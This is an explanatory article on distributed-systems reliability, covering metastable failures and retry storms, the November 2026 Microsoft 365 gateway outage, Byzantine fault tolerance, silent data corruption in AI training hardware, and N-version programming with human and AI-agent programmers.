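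The same tool can group errors by customer, and AWS describes an alarm on the percentage of customers that faults affect. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, of which 500 normally fail, and one customer sends 200 of the million. If all 200 begin to fail, the overall error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, which nobody is likely to notice, but that customer's rate is 100 percent. Grouping errors by customer would have helped in the AWS outage of October 2012, when a limit affected some customers much more than others. O'Shea writes that Amazon's most widely used dashboards help show how many customers a problem affects and which ones it affects most. But rates are noisy for customers who send few requests, since one failure in two requests gives an error rate of 50 percent.

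Counting errors by customer works only for errors the provider can see. If a request never reaches the service, or a customer's program gives up on a reply that the provider counts as a success, the provider's records show nothing wrong. Huang and Li describe an Azure service that lets customers report such problems. Azure compares the reports with its records of machine failures and recent software changes, and sends back a diagnosis. For customers who send no reports, Azure estimates the effect from its own measurements. When an update briefly freezes a machine's network, for example, Azure can measure the freeze and infer that a customer's database on that machine probably had timeouts, without collecting data from the database.

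## Failures that continue after their trigger has gone

Repairing a fault usually ends the failure it caused. In a metastable failure it doesn't, because the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the original problem has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in 2021, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, then looked for such failures at other organizations. (The first author is Lexiang Huang, not the Peng Huang who defined gray failure.)

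In Bronson's scheme, a system is in a *stable* state if its load is low enough that it recovers by itself from a temporary overload. In a *vulnerable* state the load is higher, and the system works normally only as long as nothing overloads it. A *trigger*, usually a burst of requests, overloads it for a while. That sets off a *sustaining effect*, a reaction that creates more work. The system is then in a *metastable* state, in which it stays overloaded and its goodput, the rate at which it completes work that is still useful to the requester, is close to zero.

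A failure is gray if a monitor misses it and metastable if it sustains itself after its trigger has gone, so it can be either or both. An Azure virtual machine that loses its network connection while its heartbeats continue has a gray failure, but not a metastable one, because it works again as soon as the connection returns. A metastable failure can last all day even when every monitor detects it.

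### How retries keep a server overloaded

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. It processes them in the order they arrive. A client that gets no answer within one second abandons that attempt and retries, up to two times. Normally the queue is almost empty and no client retries.

Now the server freezes for three seconds. In the first second, 700 requests join the queue. In the next, 700 new requests and 700 retries arrive, and in the third, 700 new requests and 1,400 retries. When the server resumes, 4,200 requests are waiting, which is 4.2 seconds of work. Every request it takes from the queue is more than a second old, so the client has already stopped waiting for the answer.

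The server is as fast as it was before the freeze, but the failure continues. Because every attempt times out, each request produces three attempts, and demand stays at 2,100 attempts a second. The queue grows by 1,100 a second, and goodput is zero even though the server is working at full capacity. A one-second freeze would have done no lasting harm, because only 700 requests would have been waiting. The server would have answered the oldest just in time and cleared the queue in a little over two seconds.

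While every attempt fails, the queue can shrink only if three times the arrival rate is below 1,000, which means fewer than about 333 arrivals a second. Turning away 300 of the 700 isn't enough, because the remaining 400 still create a demand of 1,200. The same threshold separates the stable state from the vulnerable one. Below 333 requests a second, no freeze can trap this server permanently, but its owner has to pay for three times the capacity that the traffic normally needs, so operators choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state.

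The server can recover in two other ways. If all clients stop retrying, demand falls to 700 requests per second, but after ten minutes of failure the queue holds about 660,000 requests, and the server needs about 37 minutes to catch up. Discarding the queued requests, nearly all of which are useless by then, is much faster, and the retries die away within seconds.

This server has a self-sustaining gray failure that its own monitors may not detect. It completes 1,000 responses a second, up from 700 before the freeze, so a monitor that counts responses would register an improvement. It can also still send heartbeats if they don't wait in the same queue. Every response arrives too late, but this is visible only in the clients' records.

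A false verdict about a component's health can also sustain a failure. In the Swedish overload of September 2026, automation kept restarting instances that were merely busy. AWS's outage of October 2025 included a similar loop.

### How an empty cache stays empty

Caches, like retries, can cause these failures. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90 percent of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second, because only 300 of them reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

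In a common design, a program that doesn't find an answer in the cache gets it from the database and then writes it to the cache. If the database works on all of the 3,000 requests it receives each second at once, it may answer every one too late. The programs then stop waiting and have nothing to write, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded, even if no client retries. If the database answered 300 of those requests in time each second, the cache would gradually refill.

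To recover, engineers have to hold traffic below 300 requests a second at first, then raise it as the cache fills. The system can handle 600 requests a second once the cache can answer half of them, and 1,500 once it can answer 80 percent.

### What 22 incidents had in common

Lexiang Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for failures that had outlasted their triggers. They found 21, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. Five of the public cases show the range:

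| Incident | Hours | Trigger | Sustaining effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, April 2011 | 66.7 | Network configuration change | Retries | Reversing the change, policy change, less load, more capacity |
| Spotify, June 2013 | 8.3 | Load from an unexpected dependency | Retries, and excessive logging of failures | Software fix, less load |
| Elasticsearch Service, April 2019 | 6.7 | Maintenance and an unspecified error | Load disrupted ZooKeeper, which caused more load | Restart, less load |
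| Google Compute Engine, October 2019 | 21.5 | Software bug | Retries | Less load, reboots, more capacity |
| IBM Cloud, June 2021 | 73.5 | Software bug | Retries | Less load, policy change, software fix |

About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors or undetected bugs, and about 35 percent of the incidents involved a burst of load. Many incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55 percent of the incidents, for example by refusing requests. The study gives the shortest outage as 1.5 hours, but its list includes outages of 10 and 70 minutes. Half of the 18 outages with a known duration lasted longer than about five and a half hours.

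Companies publish reports mainly about serious outages, so these durations are probably longer than those of metastable failures in general. The researchers also had to judge from incomplete accounts whether a sustaining effect was present, and they marked some cases as only plausible. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade, which is a better indication of how much they matter.

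The incidents led Lexiang Huang and colleagues to widen the original model. A trigger can reduce capacity instead of adding load, as when a rack of servers fails, and the sustaining effect can reduce capacity too. At Twitter, capacity fell because of garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. A longer queue fills more memory, so the program spends more time freeing it and less time answering requests, which makes the queue grow further.

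They then built three example applications and reproduced metastable failures in them. In these experiments, whether a system failed this way depended on how close it already was to its limit, how large the trigger was and how long it lasted, as with the one-second and three-second freezes.

One objection is that the idea is much older than its name. Network engineers have studied congestion collapse since the 1980s, and Lexiang Huang and colleagues agree that the phenomenon is not new. They list "retry storms", "death spirals", "cascading failures" and "persistent congestion" as earlier names for cases of it. The benefit of a common term is mostly practical. An engineer who calls an incident a retry storm will look at the retry settings, but the cache example has no retries. Asking what keeps the load above capacity now leads to the cause in both cases.

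### Finding the tipping point in advance

Testing a live service for this kind of failure is slow and expensive because the outcome depends on many settings. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools from AWS and its academic partners that narrows down which settings to test. An engineer first writes a few lines of code that specify how fast requests arrive, how long each takes, how many threads handle them, how many the queue can hold, and when and how often clients retry. The code leaves out what the service does with a request.

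In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally gets 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times, so if every attempt failed, demand would reach 30 requests a second. The queue can hold 150 requests.

The first tool turns the description into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Here a state is the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. The tool draws a map of these states, with arrows showing the most likely next move. In the example, the arrows lead back to an empty queue until the queue holds about 40 requests and at least 30 more are waiting for a retry. Beyond that point, they lead to a full queue. The map takes milliseconds to draw, so the engineer can quickly try other settings. The model can also estimate how long the system would take to recover from a full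 queue.

Isaacs and colleagues use the same model to define metastability more exactly. A system is metastable, roughly, if it quickly settles into one of two or more groups of states and then takes far longer to move to another. Under this definition, a metastable system can eventually recover by chance, but that may not help much if the expected wait is a week.

The Markov chain is approximate, partly because it doesn't track each client's timeout. A second tool therefore simulates individual requests. Isaacs and colleagues simulated five minutes at the normal rate of 5 requests a second, ten minutes at 15, then thirty minutes at 5 again. The server stayed stuck after the burst with a queue limit of 150 but recovered with a limit of 35.

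The difference comes from how long each queue takes to clear. A full queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds, three times as long as the clients wait, whereas a full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds. With the shorter queue, the server rejects more requests, but it can usually answer the ones it accepts before the clients stop waiting.

A third tool runs a dummy service, which sleeps instead of working, on Amazon's real infrastructure. The dummy service also got stuck, but the share of requests that were retries was 20 percent higher than in the simulation, and the researchers were still investigating why. Finally, engineers can test the real service with the settings that the models predict will fail. Isaacs and colleagues had heard that the 2022 reproductions took "heroic work", but they found a failing configuration with little effort using their models.

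They report that fairly simple models were enough to study several kinds of failure in a variety of AWS services, and they have simulated up to three interdependent services. The published example, which has one server and one thread, is good evidence that the method can find a tipping point in a correctly described system, but the method won't find a loop that the description omits.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that earlier work describes the symptoms of these failures without explaining their cause. They trace each failure to a metastable fault, a cycle in which one component's attempt to recover makes recovery harder for another. In a retry storm, a client resends a request, which lengthens the server's queue. The server tries to clear the queue but spends much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.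 Newer requests wait longer, so their clients resend them too. The client and server would each recover if the other stopped reacting.

Such a cycle can exist for years without causing a failure. Whether it causes one depends on scheduling, the order in which components do their work. A server that treats a retry like any other request makes such a failure possible.

Engineers can study this by modeling the components, their messages and their scheduling rules in a language called Nyx. In one model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, and clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit, even though new requests are again arriving at the normal rate.

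Each run of the model tests one surge. To rule out the failure, the designer has to prove that the system returns to normal after any shock of a stated kind, such as a number of servers crashing. The proof covers every cycle that this kind of shock could set off, including ones nobody has found. It doesn't cover other kinds of shock, and it applies to the real system only if the model matches that system.

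Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied the method to retry storms, the cache failure and an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The number of active servers there kept rising and falling. The researchers designed a program to manage the servers and proved that it avoids the problem. The case is their best argument against defining metastability as overload, since the main symptom was this oscillation. They present the method as an early step towards production use.

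### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, receives its traffic through a group of network gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a defective Windows fix made specifically for these servers. In *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Constantin (2026) describes the defect as lock contention, in which threads compete for the same lock. Under certain loads, the contention used up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

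The defect caused no noticeable trouble for more than three months. Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. The test traffic also differed from real customer traffic.

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, automatically moved from another gateway to the one that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16 percent more traffic than usual even without the traffic from Teams. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to a separate issue the day before, but its final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance.

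For the next 15 hours, servers failed here and there, but Microsoft had little idea that a larger problem was developing, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Then North American traffic reached its daily peak, and from 16:20 UTC most Exchange Online users could not open their mailboxes.

When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the servers that still worked, which raised their load until they hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. If a fifth of the servers had to carry all the traffic, each would get five times its usual share. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the extra load during this period to the rerouting, not to an overall increase in traffic.

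The failure spread beyond one region despite barriers meant to contain it. Microsoft Teams and several other services could move to another gateway, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

Restarting the servers did not solve the problem, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they came back. Microsoft's tools for undoing changes were of little use because the faulty change was months old. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. They brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). The official duration was 23 hours and 50 minutes, though Redmond had email again after nearly 18 hours (Redmond, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, 2026).

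Much of this fits the definition of a metastable failure. The gateway had worked for months with the defect, but in a state that was vulnerable to overload. The missing capacity, the Teams traffic and the daily peak together were the trigger. Rerouting and waiting traffic then kept the servers overloaded. The repair began at 2:20 a.m. New York time, many hours after the peak that had set off the collapse.

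The defect makes it difficult to classify this failure as metastable. Lexiang Huang and colleagues write that the root cause of a metastable failure is the way a system normally works, rather than a specific software bug, and Microsoft says that the three conditions would have caused no disruption without the defect. If the defect counts as the trigger, then the trigger was present throughout, and the failure ended after engineers removed it, as an ordinary failure would. However, the 2022 study does not always apply this distinction strictly, since it includes a failure at Facebook that a software bug sustained.

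It is unclear whether servers with the defect could have recovered if engineers had let traffic back slowly enough. During the outage, Microsoft announced a trial of this kind in a status post quoted in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Engineers were to isolate some of the servers, restart the affected parts and check whether they stayed stable as traffic returned, but the post doesn't give the result. The most plausible reading of the available evidence is that the defect made the gateway vulnerable and the outage then sustained itself. It was not mainly a gray failure, because Microsoft recognized the problem about ten minutes after the recorded start of the disruption.

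### Limits on load and retries

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the system can answer the others. In the retry example, blocking requests before clients send them would work only if the block turned away more than half of the users. It is better for the server to refuse a request whenever 500 are already waiting. The server then answers every accepted request within about half a second, so its 1,000 responses a second are useful again. Only 700 new requests arrive each second, so the retries soon stop.

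For load shedding to help, refusing a request must take far fewer resources than answering it. At Spotify, the extra logging that followed each failure helped to sustain the outage. Load shedding can also turn an overload into a gray failure for some customers, as AWS's limit on management requests did in October 2012.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of the original requests. With a budget of 10 percent, demand in the example could not exceed 770 requests a second, and after the three-second freeze the server would answer in time again within six seconds. Budgets matter even more when services call each other in a chain. If a website, a service behind it and that service's database client each make up to three attempts, one user request can cause 27 database queries. With a 10 percent budget at each of the three levels, the average is at most 1.33 queries per user request.

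A retry budget also blocks useful retries. Suppose a gray failure makes one attempt in five fail at random. With two retries, only 0.8 percent of requests fail completely. If a budget limits retries to 10 percent of requests, clients can retry only half of the failed requests, and 12 percent of all requests fail. Many users would notice the fault, but the provider would also be less likely to overlook it.

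A less drastic option is to make clients wait longer between retries. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, doubling the wait after each attempt eliminates the failure. Clients in that model never stop retrying, so longer waits reduce the number of retries per second. If clients instead always make exactly three attempts, longer waits only spread those attempts out, and demand still reaches 2,100 in a long failure.

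The researchers prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which doesn't make clients wait longer to retry. After the three-second freeze, 2,100 of the 4,200 waiting requests are originals. The server can process these first and would answer new requests in time again after about four seconds, without rejecting any requests. This requires clients to label their retries, and a provider can't always rely on its customers' software to do that.

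A circuit breaker is client software that stops sending requests to a component after too many have failed. After a pause it sends a few trial requests and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. If every client in the example had one, the server could clear its 4,200 waiting requests in about four seconds. Because a circuit breaker reacts to the errors its client encounters, it can also respond to a gray failure that heartbeats miss.

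A circuit breaker is a failure detector, and can be wrong. If one of a database's ten partitions fails, a breaker that counts all errors together may also block requests to the nine that work. With a higher error threshold, it may keep sending requests to the failed partition. Breakers that all let traffic resume at the same moment can also overload the server again.

Limiting retries doesn't help when a cache has been emptied, because the 3,000 requests that reach the database each second are first attempts. It also wouldn't have stopped Microsoft's system from moving the traffic of failed servers onto working ones. Kubernetes slows its evictions when many machines look unhealthy at once. A similar limit on rerouting might have kept more of the gateway running, but it would have left the users of the first failed servers without email.

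## Components that give wrong answers, and why most systems assume they will not

An overloaded server answers late or not at all. A component can also answer promptly and be wrong, or give different answers to different machines. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after the story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them may be traitors who try to confuse the rest. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

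- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies a piece of information, such as a radar, a clock or the leader of a database. The lieutenants are the machines that use the information, and a traitor is a faulty part, which need not be malicious. For example, a faulty circuit can output a voltage between those for 0 and 1, and two processors on the same wire may then read different values.

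### Why three machines can't cope with one liar

With a commander and two lieutenants, B and C, no method works if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but C is a traitor and tells B that the order was to retreat. B has to attack, because a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders B to attack and C to retreat. C truthfully tells B that the order was to retreat. B has received the same two messages as before, so B attacks again.

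C is in the same position and must obey a direct order to retreat, whatever B reports. When the commander is the traitor, B therefore attacks and C retreats, although both are loyal. Further messages don't help if the traitor lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong, and refer readers to the rigorous proof in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Before that proof, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a faulty one.

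The detection tool Panorama also has difficulty telling which node is at fault when one ZooKeeper follower reports that the leader is failing.

The result for three generals extends to larger groups, and in general coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If a method let six generals cope with two traitors, for example, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, because the traitor would control only two parts. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, no such method exists.

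Four generals are enough to reach agreement when one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each passes it on to the other two. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant ends up with two copies of the true order and one false order, and follows the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on exactly what they received, so they all end up with the same three orders and make the same choice.

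This takes nine messages, three from the commander and six between the lieutenants. With seven generals and two traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay what they heard from each other, and the total rises to 156. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower the number of generals required.

Three generals are enough to cope with one traitor if orders are signed and nobody can forge or alter them. A lieutenant then can't invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants find out when they compare them, and both can fall back on a default such as retreat.

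### Agreement in practice

Most replicated systems use protocols that tolerate only crashes. Liskov and Cowling's *Viewstamped Replication Revisited* describes one of the oldest, which dates from the 1980s. Such protocols need 2f + 1 machines to survive f crashes. With three machines, a write counts as complete once two of them have stored it. If one machine then crashes, at least one of the other two has the write. The crash model assumes that this machine gives either the right answer or none.

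Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented a protocol that tolerates wrong answers too, and was fast enough to use. It needs 3f + 1 machines even though it uses signatures, because it is designed for networks with no known limit on delay. The journal version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), gives the reason. Of n machines, f may be faulty and silent, so the service has to proceed after hearing from n − f. Any two groups of that size have at least n − 2f machines in common. But the silent machines may only have been slow, in which case f of the machines in common may be the faulty ones. At least one honest machine has to remain, so

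n − 3f ≥ 1

With one possible fault, the service needs four machines and acts when three of them agree. A request then goes through five steps:

1. The client sends the request to the primary, the machine currently in charge.
2. The primary gives the request a number, which sets its place in the order of execution, and sends it to the three backups.
3. Each backup sends all the other machines a message that it accepts this number for this request. Once a machine has matching messages from three of the four (counting its own), no other request can get the same number. A second request would also need the support of three machines, including at least one honest machine that had already supported the first.
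4. Each machine tells the others that it has this proof, and carries out the request once three machines have done so. This extra round preserves the order if a new primary takes over.
5. Every machine sends its result to the client, which accepts a result when two machines agree on it. At most one can be faulty, so at least one of the two is honest.

The table compares the overhead with that of Viewstamped Replication. The message counts are for one write with every machine working, and they include the client's request and the replies.

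| | Crash faults only | Byzantine faults |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed for one fault | 3 | 4 |
| Machines that must agree | 2 | 3 |
| Messages per write | 6 | 29 |
| Machines needed for two faults | 5 | 7 |
| Messages per write | 10 | 92 |

A busy system can handle requests in groups, so that one set of these messages serves many requests. Castro and Liskov built a file service this way, and in their 1999 test it was 3 percent slower than a standard file service on one machine. In the 2002 tests, it ranged from 2 percent faster to 24 percent slower. These figures don't include the price of the extra machines.

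The 2002 version also restores each machine to a good state at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. The service can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the machines fail within a window that may be only a few minutes long. These regular recoveries help against gray failures because they don't depend on detecting a fault. But the protocol protects correctness much better than speed. The backups replace a primary when a timer runs out, so a primary that always answers just in time can keep the whole service slow.

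Byzantine agreement is common in the control of aircraft and spacecraft and in blockchains, which are records that organizations keep jointly without trusting each other. Murat Demirbas's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of the 1999 paper of the same name, describes that paper's protocol as the ancestor of most later ones, including LibraBFT, which Facebook's planned digital currency was to use. Hyperledger Fabric, blockchain software for businesses, orders transactions with a variant of the 1999 protocol.

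### The case for assuming crashes

Inside a single company's data centres, most systems still assume that machines either work correctly or stop. Cost is one reason, and complexity is another. *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook, 2020), an account of an outage at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to build correctly and debug.

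Another reason is that a company owns all of its servers, so it has less need than a blockchain to guard against dishonest members. In a review likewise titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), Adrian Colyer liked the idea of a defence against attackers who are already inside the network, but doubted that it justified its high overhead. An attacker who controls a company's core servers can usually do harm without interfering with agreement. For example, Castro and Liskov's protocol doesn't stop a compromised machine from leaking data.

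Checksums provide much of the protection for far less money. A receiving machine can use them to detect and discard a damaged message, which turns a wrong answer into a missing one. Crash-tolerant protocols can handle missing messages.

The last argument is that copies tend to fail together. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that replication helps little when the same cause is likely to break several replicas, and that their protocol can't mask a software error that occurs in all of them at once. If four machines run the same program and it miscalculates a bill, all four will agree on the wrong amount. The protocol can mask errors that depend on chance, such as those caused by the exact timing of two threads, because these rarely occur in every replica at the same moment.

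### S3, Cloudflare and aircraft

On Sunday, July 20, 2008, a few damaged messages brought down Amazon's storage service, S3. Its servers shared information about the state of the system by gossip, with each machine passing on what it knew, including what it had heard from others. According to Amazon's account, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, a handful of messages each had one wrong bit, which left them intelligible but made their information false. All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008), a post by Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, confirms that this was the root cause. Network Computing's *Amazon S3 Suffers Outage* (2008) reports that the trouble began at about 8:40 a.m. Pacific time, and that European service was normal again by 3 p.m. and US service by 5 p.m.

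Replication made the problem worse. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* points out that gossip has no master and quickly spreads information to any machine that accepts it. It describes a similar risk when a process regularly copies its state to a backup. If that state is corrupt and the first process fails, the backup takes over with the same corruption and soon fails too.

The S3 outage is a clear case of a Byzantine fault in an ordinary data centre, but Amazon didn't necessarily need Byzantine agreement to prevent it. A checksum on the gossip messages, computed before the bit changed, would have caught the error. Amazon already protected customers' data with MD5 checksums but had not applied them to these messages.

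A month earlier, a single S3 load balancer had corrupted customers' files, and the problem affected customers who used checksums to verify their data. Amazon then promised to look for unusual rates of error 400 among requests with checksums, which suggests that its monitoring had not been doing so. (This is the code for a sender's mistake, which Azure's monitoring discounted in 2026.)

Cloudflare's report on its outage is weaker evidence than its title implies. On November 2, 2020, a network switch began to drop some of the packets it received, while parts of its software kept working. The fault cut off one of three machines running etcd, a store that other systems use to coordinate, from the leader. The third machine could still reach both. The cut-off machine repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while the third voted for the old leader. Elections block writes, so nothing could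 write to etcd until the switch recovered six minutes after the fault began.

By then, two database clusters had been unable to confirm through etcd that their main databases were healthy, and automation had promoted a replica in each. Because of a defect, each promotion forced a rebuild of all the other replicas. One of the clusters authenticated Cloudflare's users, and its new main database couldn't handle the load alone. The six-minute fault led to 6 hours and 33 minutes of disruption, during which up to a quarter of requests to Cloudflare's API failed and its dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal.

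Lianza and Snook called this a Byzantine fault because the three machines had conflicting information. They added a postscript after readers objected, accepting that "omission fault" was a better name, meaning that messages went missing. No machine sent a false message. The switch caused a partial partition, which systems can survive without Byzantine agreement. The outage is still evidence against the crash assumption, because the switch kept running without working correctly.

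The best case for full Byzantine tolerance comes from aircraft and spacecraft. An aircraft can't wait eight hours for engineers to find a corrupted message. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, describe a series of incidents in a large airliner's digital controls that almost led to the grounding of the entire type. A NASA page of test stories reports several failures of agreement on the space shuttle, which happened because the system mishandled Byzantine faults. It adds that the immediate cause of such failures is typically a badly designed mechanism for detecting and isolating faults, rather than the initial physical fault. These cases show that Byzantine faults occur without any attacker, but they don't show how often.

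### Processors that calculate wrongly

A checksum doesn't catch an error the processor made before computing the checksum, because the checksum then matches the wrong result. Engineers call a wrong result that raises no error silent data corruption. In 2021, teams at Google and Meta each reported silent data corruption caused by defects in individual processors. Such defects may cause errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

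Training runs for large AI models give some idea of how often silent corruption happens. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to it while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 processors. That is one every nine days for the whole job, or about one every 400 years for a single processor. Meta could count only the corruption that somebody noticed. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

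To measure the errors directly, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one in parallel and compared the results at each stage. Healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference was an error.

Error rates varied enormously among the faulty machines. On the worst, an average of 2.9 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. Another machine had errors in only one of the four types, at a rate of about 7 in a million billion. Three machines made no errors in this experiment, but all 15 made errors at some point in a second experiment with a deeper model. The errors often came in bursts, separated by long periods without any.

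This makes faulty machines hard to screen out. The cloud company runs stress tests on each new machine, followed by a short training job whose correct results it already knows. It repeats the tests when a customer returns a machine, but can't run them while the customer is using it, which may be for months. Some of the 15 machines had passed at first and failed only after being used for training. A test can also miss rare errors by chance. If a machine makes one error a week at random, a one-hour test has about a 1 in 170 chance of catching it.

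Engineers track training by watching the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve, but the loss may not reveal the corruption either. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the loss on faulty machines stayed close to normal while the model's internal values drifted from the correct ones. The error in a single training step was never more than about 5 percent of the step's size. When the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) existing models, most faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. On some, the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

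*TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the damage can lower the quality of the finished model without being noticed. It adds that the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm, since some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent faults and found that even an error that starts in one place can seriously disrupt training. It says that such errors get past the error-correcting codes that protect computer memory.

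The surest defence is to do every calculation twice on different machines and compare the results, but this halves the work that the machines can do. Even if each of Meta's six interruptions had wasted a full day, the loss would have been only 11 percent of the 54 days. That favours defences that need less computation, although it ignores any corruption that nobody found. Existing methods include watching overall training signals for anomalies and checking only selected calculations. The method in *TrainSDC* kept results close to normal when faults were rare, and let training succeed when faults were frequent enough to make unprotected training fail.

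### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Repeating a calculation on a second processor helps catch wrong answers because the two processors are unlikely to have the same defect. This helps less with software bugs, since replicas usually run the same software and so share its bugs. One proposed solution is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write their own versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote on the results. It works best if the versions fail independently.

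Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. A total of 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

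Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The programmers had not copied from each other. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson initially examined involved versions from both universities. The researchers offered several possible explanations but did not choose between them. One is that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes. In one case, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers measured the angle at one of the points, and more than one forgot that both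 0 and 180 degrees indicate a straight line.

One criticism of the experiment is that it used students instead of professionals. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, and they later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code notes that later studies found much lower error rates, so using students may have raised the number of failures, but those studies found shared faults too. The result means that calculations that assume versions fail independently overstate the benefit of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson stressed that it doesn't make the technique useless, and that they had tested only one small problem.

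*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers and measured the benefit of voting. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On average, these 48 failed on 387 of a million inputs, while a vote among three of them failed on 131. Voting therefore cut failures to about a third, but the paper's figures imply that it would have cut them to less than a thousandth, or about 0.3 per million inputs, if the programs had failed independently.

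Most of the faults came from a few hard parts of the task. In one, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. When the points are almost in a line, for instance, the circle through all three is huge, but the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two.

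Two versions of a program can be enough where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, which had two programs for its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if their results differed for too long. Swedish railways used two programs for signals and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Unless both programs make the same mistake, comparing them turns a wrong answer into a stop, so the rest of the system can rely on the crash assumption.

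### Which gray failures are Byzantine

The Byzantine model allows any behaviour, so every gray failure trivially fits it. The choice of defence depends on whether a component gave false information or only failed to deliver something in time.

| Failure | What the faulty part did | Kind | A defence that could have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck ZooKeeper leader | Sent heartbeats but completed no writes | Omission | A check that writes finish |
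| Facebook's slow network card | Sent correct data far too late | Slow | Comparison with other machines |
| Cloudflare's switch, 2020 | Dropped some packets | Omission | A better election rule |
| S3's gossip, 2008 | Spread false information about the system | Byzantine | Checksums on the messages |
| Defective processor in training | Produced wrong values | Byzantine | Repeating the calculation elsewhere |

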